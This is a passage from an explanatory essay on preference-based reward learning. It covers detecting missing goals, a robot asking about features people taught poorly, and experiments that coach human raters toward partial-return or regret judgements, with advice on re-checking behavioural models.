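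The method can also miss a gap. Suppose the laptop usually sits beside the person, so routes that avoid one tend to avoid the other. Perhaps 17 of the 20 answers would then fit the laptop goal, which gives a β of 1.7 and no warning. The error would appear only when the person moved to another chair. A designer therefore needs some questions for which the listed goals and other plausible goals imply different answers.

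Someone also has to decide how low β must be to count as a warning. The natural way is to measure β for people whose goal is on the list as they do the same task through the same interface, which is another test against human behaviour.

### Asking about what people taught badly

People may also teach a goal badly because they can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer carefully around the laptop and forget about the person in the next chair. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to identify which features the teacher handled poorly, and a language model to identify features that are probably irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones matter little. It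 then chooses pairs of routes to ask about that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty.

In simulations, this outperformed the standard method of choosing questions by an average of 13 percent after five questions and 11 percent after ten. Merker and colleagues also tested it with 12 people, adding a sentence to some questions to explain which feature the robot was unsure about. Both the corrected starting beliefs and the explanations helped the robot recover the reward function, and they helped more together. People also found the questions easier with the explanations.

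The study did not test the diagnosis on these participants, because the researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features. They had also told everyone what the robot's objectives were. In the simulations, a robot that wrongly discarded a well-taught feature started at a disadvantage. The method can diagnose only the features on its list, so the robot can't ask about "distance to the person" if that feature is missing.

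The explanations also changed what people's answers meant. When the robot asks someone to focus on distance to the person, its behavioural model assumes that they ignore everything else, so it can't learn from their answers how to balance that distance against, say, keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, performance improved over the first few such questions and then declined. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all. If people keep balancing features after the robot has asked them not to, the explanations have introduced a new error into the model.

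### Bringing people closer to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the idea of changing people's answers much further. They tried three methods of getting people to judge by a chosen rule, either partial return or regret, in the driving game whose rewards everyone had learned.

The first method was to display the relevant quantity beside each segment. One group of 39 people saw each segment's partial return, a group of 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use these numbers. This method can't work in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the system is trying to learn, but it shows how much people's answers can change.

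The second was training. Ten people learned to calculate partial return, and ten learned an equivalent of regret, the highest final score still possible after the segment. They practised on 12 pairs with feedback and were told which considerations to ignore. Then they and ten untrained people each judged 50 pairs without help.

The third method changed only the question that each group of nine people was asked. The researchers asked the control group, "Which path do you prefer?" They asked a second group which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage answers based on partial return, and a third group which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage answers based on regret.

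The table shows how often people's answers agreed with a noiseless version of each rule. The last experiment added the tunnels with random exits, where regret differs from the change in expected return.

| Method | Rule encouraged | Agreement without the method | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 49% | 75% |
| | Regret | 56% | 76% |
| Training | Partial return | 54% | 76% |
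| | Regret | 69% | 75% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60% | 86% |
| | Regret | 73% | 73% |
| New question | Partial return | 55% | 65% |
| | Regret | 70% | 69% |
| New question, with tunnels | Expected return | 68% | 69% |
| | Regret | 66% | 61% |

Displaying the quantity worked for both rules, and so did training people in the same game. Rewording the question worked only for partial return, and with tunnels it had no significant effect in the intended direction. The question meant to encourage expected return ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") instead made people's answers fit the regret model significantly better than the control group's did.

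The significance tests treated every answer as separate evidence, although each person gave about 50, so they probably overstate how certain the results are. The researchers also removed many people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

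### Why the regret training did not carry over

A real designer would have to train raters on a practice task and then have them rate a different one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a new game, with different rewards, in which a spaceship crosses an asteroid field to reach the earth. People trained on partial return in the driving game followed it closely in the new one, but people trained on regret followed it no more than untrained people did.

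The researchers suspect fatigue. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4, and the partial-return group rated it at 1.2. The regret group also rated their own ability to work out the quantity lower, at 4.6 out of 7 against 6.0. Regret takes more work because it requires estimating the best possible score from wherever the segment ends. Untrained people already agreed with regret 73 percent of the time, which left less room for improvement, but still a fair amount. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it, but they haven't tested this.

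Closer agreement with a rule didn't always produce better rewards. After the training in the driving game, answers based on partial return often led to poor driving when the learner also assumed partial return. The likely reason is that such answers don't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. When the researchers added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which only one segment reached the goal early, near-optimal driving became more common. So even when people follow the assumed rule well, the learned reward can be poor if the designer asks them to compare the wrong pairs of segments.

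The opposite happened in the spaceship game. The regret training didn't bring people's answers closer to the regret model, yet rewards learned from those answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from untrained people's answers. With only ten people in each group, this result may be due to chance.

### Whether coaching replaces testing

A designer who coaches raters to follow a model still has to check that the coaching works on the task in question, even if the model was chosen for its mathematical advantages rather than its match to how people naturally judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to compare people's answers with the rule's predictions to learn that their training worked in one game and failed in another.

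That test is harder outside a game because nobody has assigned the rewards. A designer could train raters on a game, check them there and assume the training carries over, but that assumption failed for regret.

It is less clear whether coached answers still record people's own preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods don't change a person's reward function, only how the person uses it to answer. Their experiments can't confirm this, because all the participants were working from the same assigned rewards. A method that changed what people wanted might have produced the same results.

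Some kinds of coaching are safer than others because they preserve information about what raters want. If raters are told to judge only what happens within the clip, one who hates delays and one who hates bumps can both follow the instruction and still give different answers, so their answers still carry that information. If they are told to prefer whichever clip has fewer bumps, both will give the same answer and the information is lost. The answers would fit the designer's model better, but the system would be learning the designer's preference.

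The trained groups fell in between. The partial-return group said which path had the highest score so far, and the regret group said which had the highest possible final score, rather than which path they preferred. When the researchers asked how often people agreed that the path with the higher number was better, the partial-return group averaged 4.2 out of 7 and the regret group 6.3. So some people probably didn't think the score they reported determined which path was better.

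Coached answers cause harm when a learner stores them as people's overall preferences, but not when it treats them as reports about scores. Someone can truthfully say that one clip had better immediate outcomes while preferring the other clip overall, and a learner can use both facts if it has a record of which question each answer addressed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different rules for this reason. Answers based on partial return show that people would rather win a lottery than lose it, while answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

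People can also adjust their answers without coaching. Treiman and colleagues, cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, found that people who believe they are training a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm. Uncoached answers are therefore not necessarily a more accurate record of what someone wants than coached ones.

### When to check again

None of these experiments measured how quickly a behavioural model goes out of date, so any fixed timetable would be a guess. It makes more sense to repeat the checks whenever something changes that could affect people's answers:

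- **The people.** Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues couldn't find a tenth suitable person for one group before the pool of available participants might have changed. They settled for nine per group, because they were no longer confident that later recruits would come from the same population.
- **The task.** Training that worked in the driving game failed in the spaceship game, even though both involved moving around a grid.
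- **The interface.** Changing one question raised agreement with partial return from 55 to 65 percent. A new layout, a new set of instructions or a switch from comparisons to ratings could matter as much.
- **The system.** An old accuracy score may no longer apply once training has changed a language model's responses.

People's answers can also drift when nothing else changes. Davidson's subjects, for example, grew more consistent from one session to the next. A designer can watch for this drift by mixing a few test questions, some new and some repeated, into ordinary work.

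The checks don't have to be large, but very small ones are of little use. Suppose a model normally predicts 75 percent of answers correctly. With 200 new answers, chance alone would rarely lower the score below about 69 percent, so a real fall to 65 would usually show. With 50 answers, chance could lower it to about 63, so the same fall would often go unnoticed. The answers should come from many people, because 200 answers from four raters mostly reflect the habits of those four.

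If the score falls, the designer can use the repeated questions to help find out why. Raters who have started to contradict themselves are probably noisier than before, so the designer can begin by refitting β. If raters still answer consistently but the model no longer predicts their answers, refitting β won't help much. The model is leaving out something that influences their choices, and the quickest way to find it may be to ask them.
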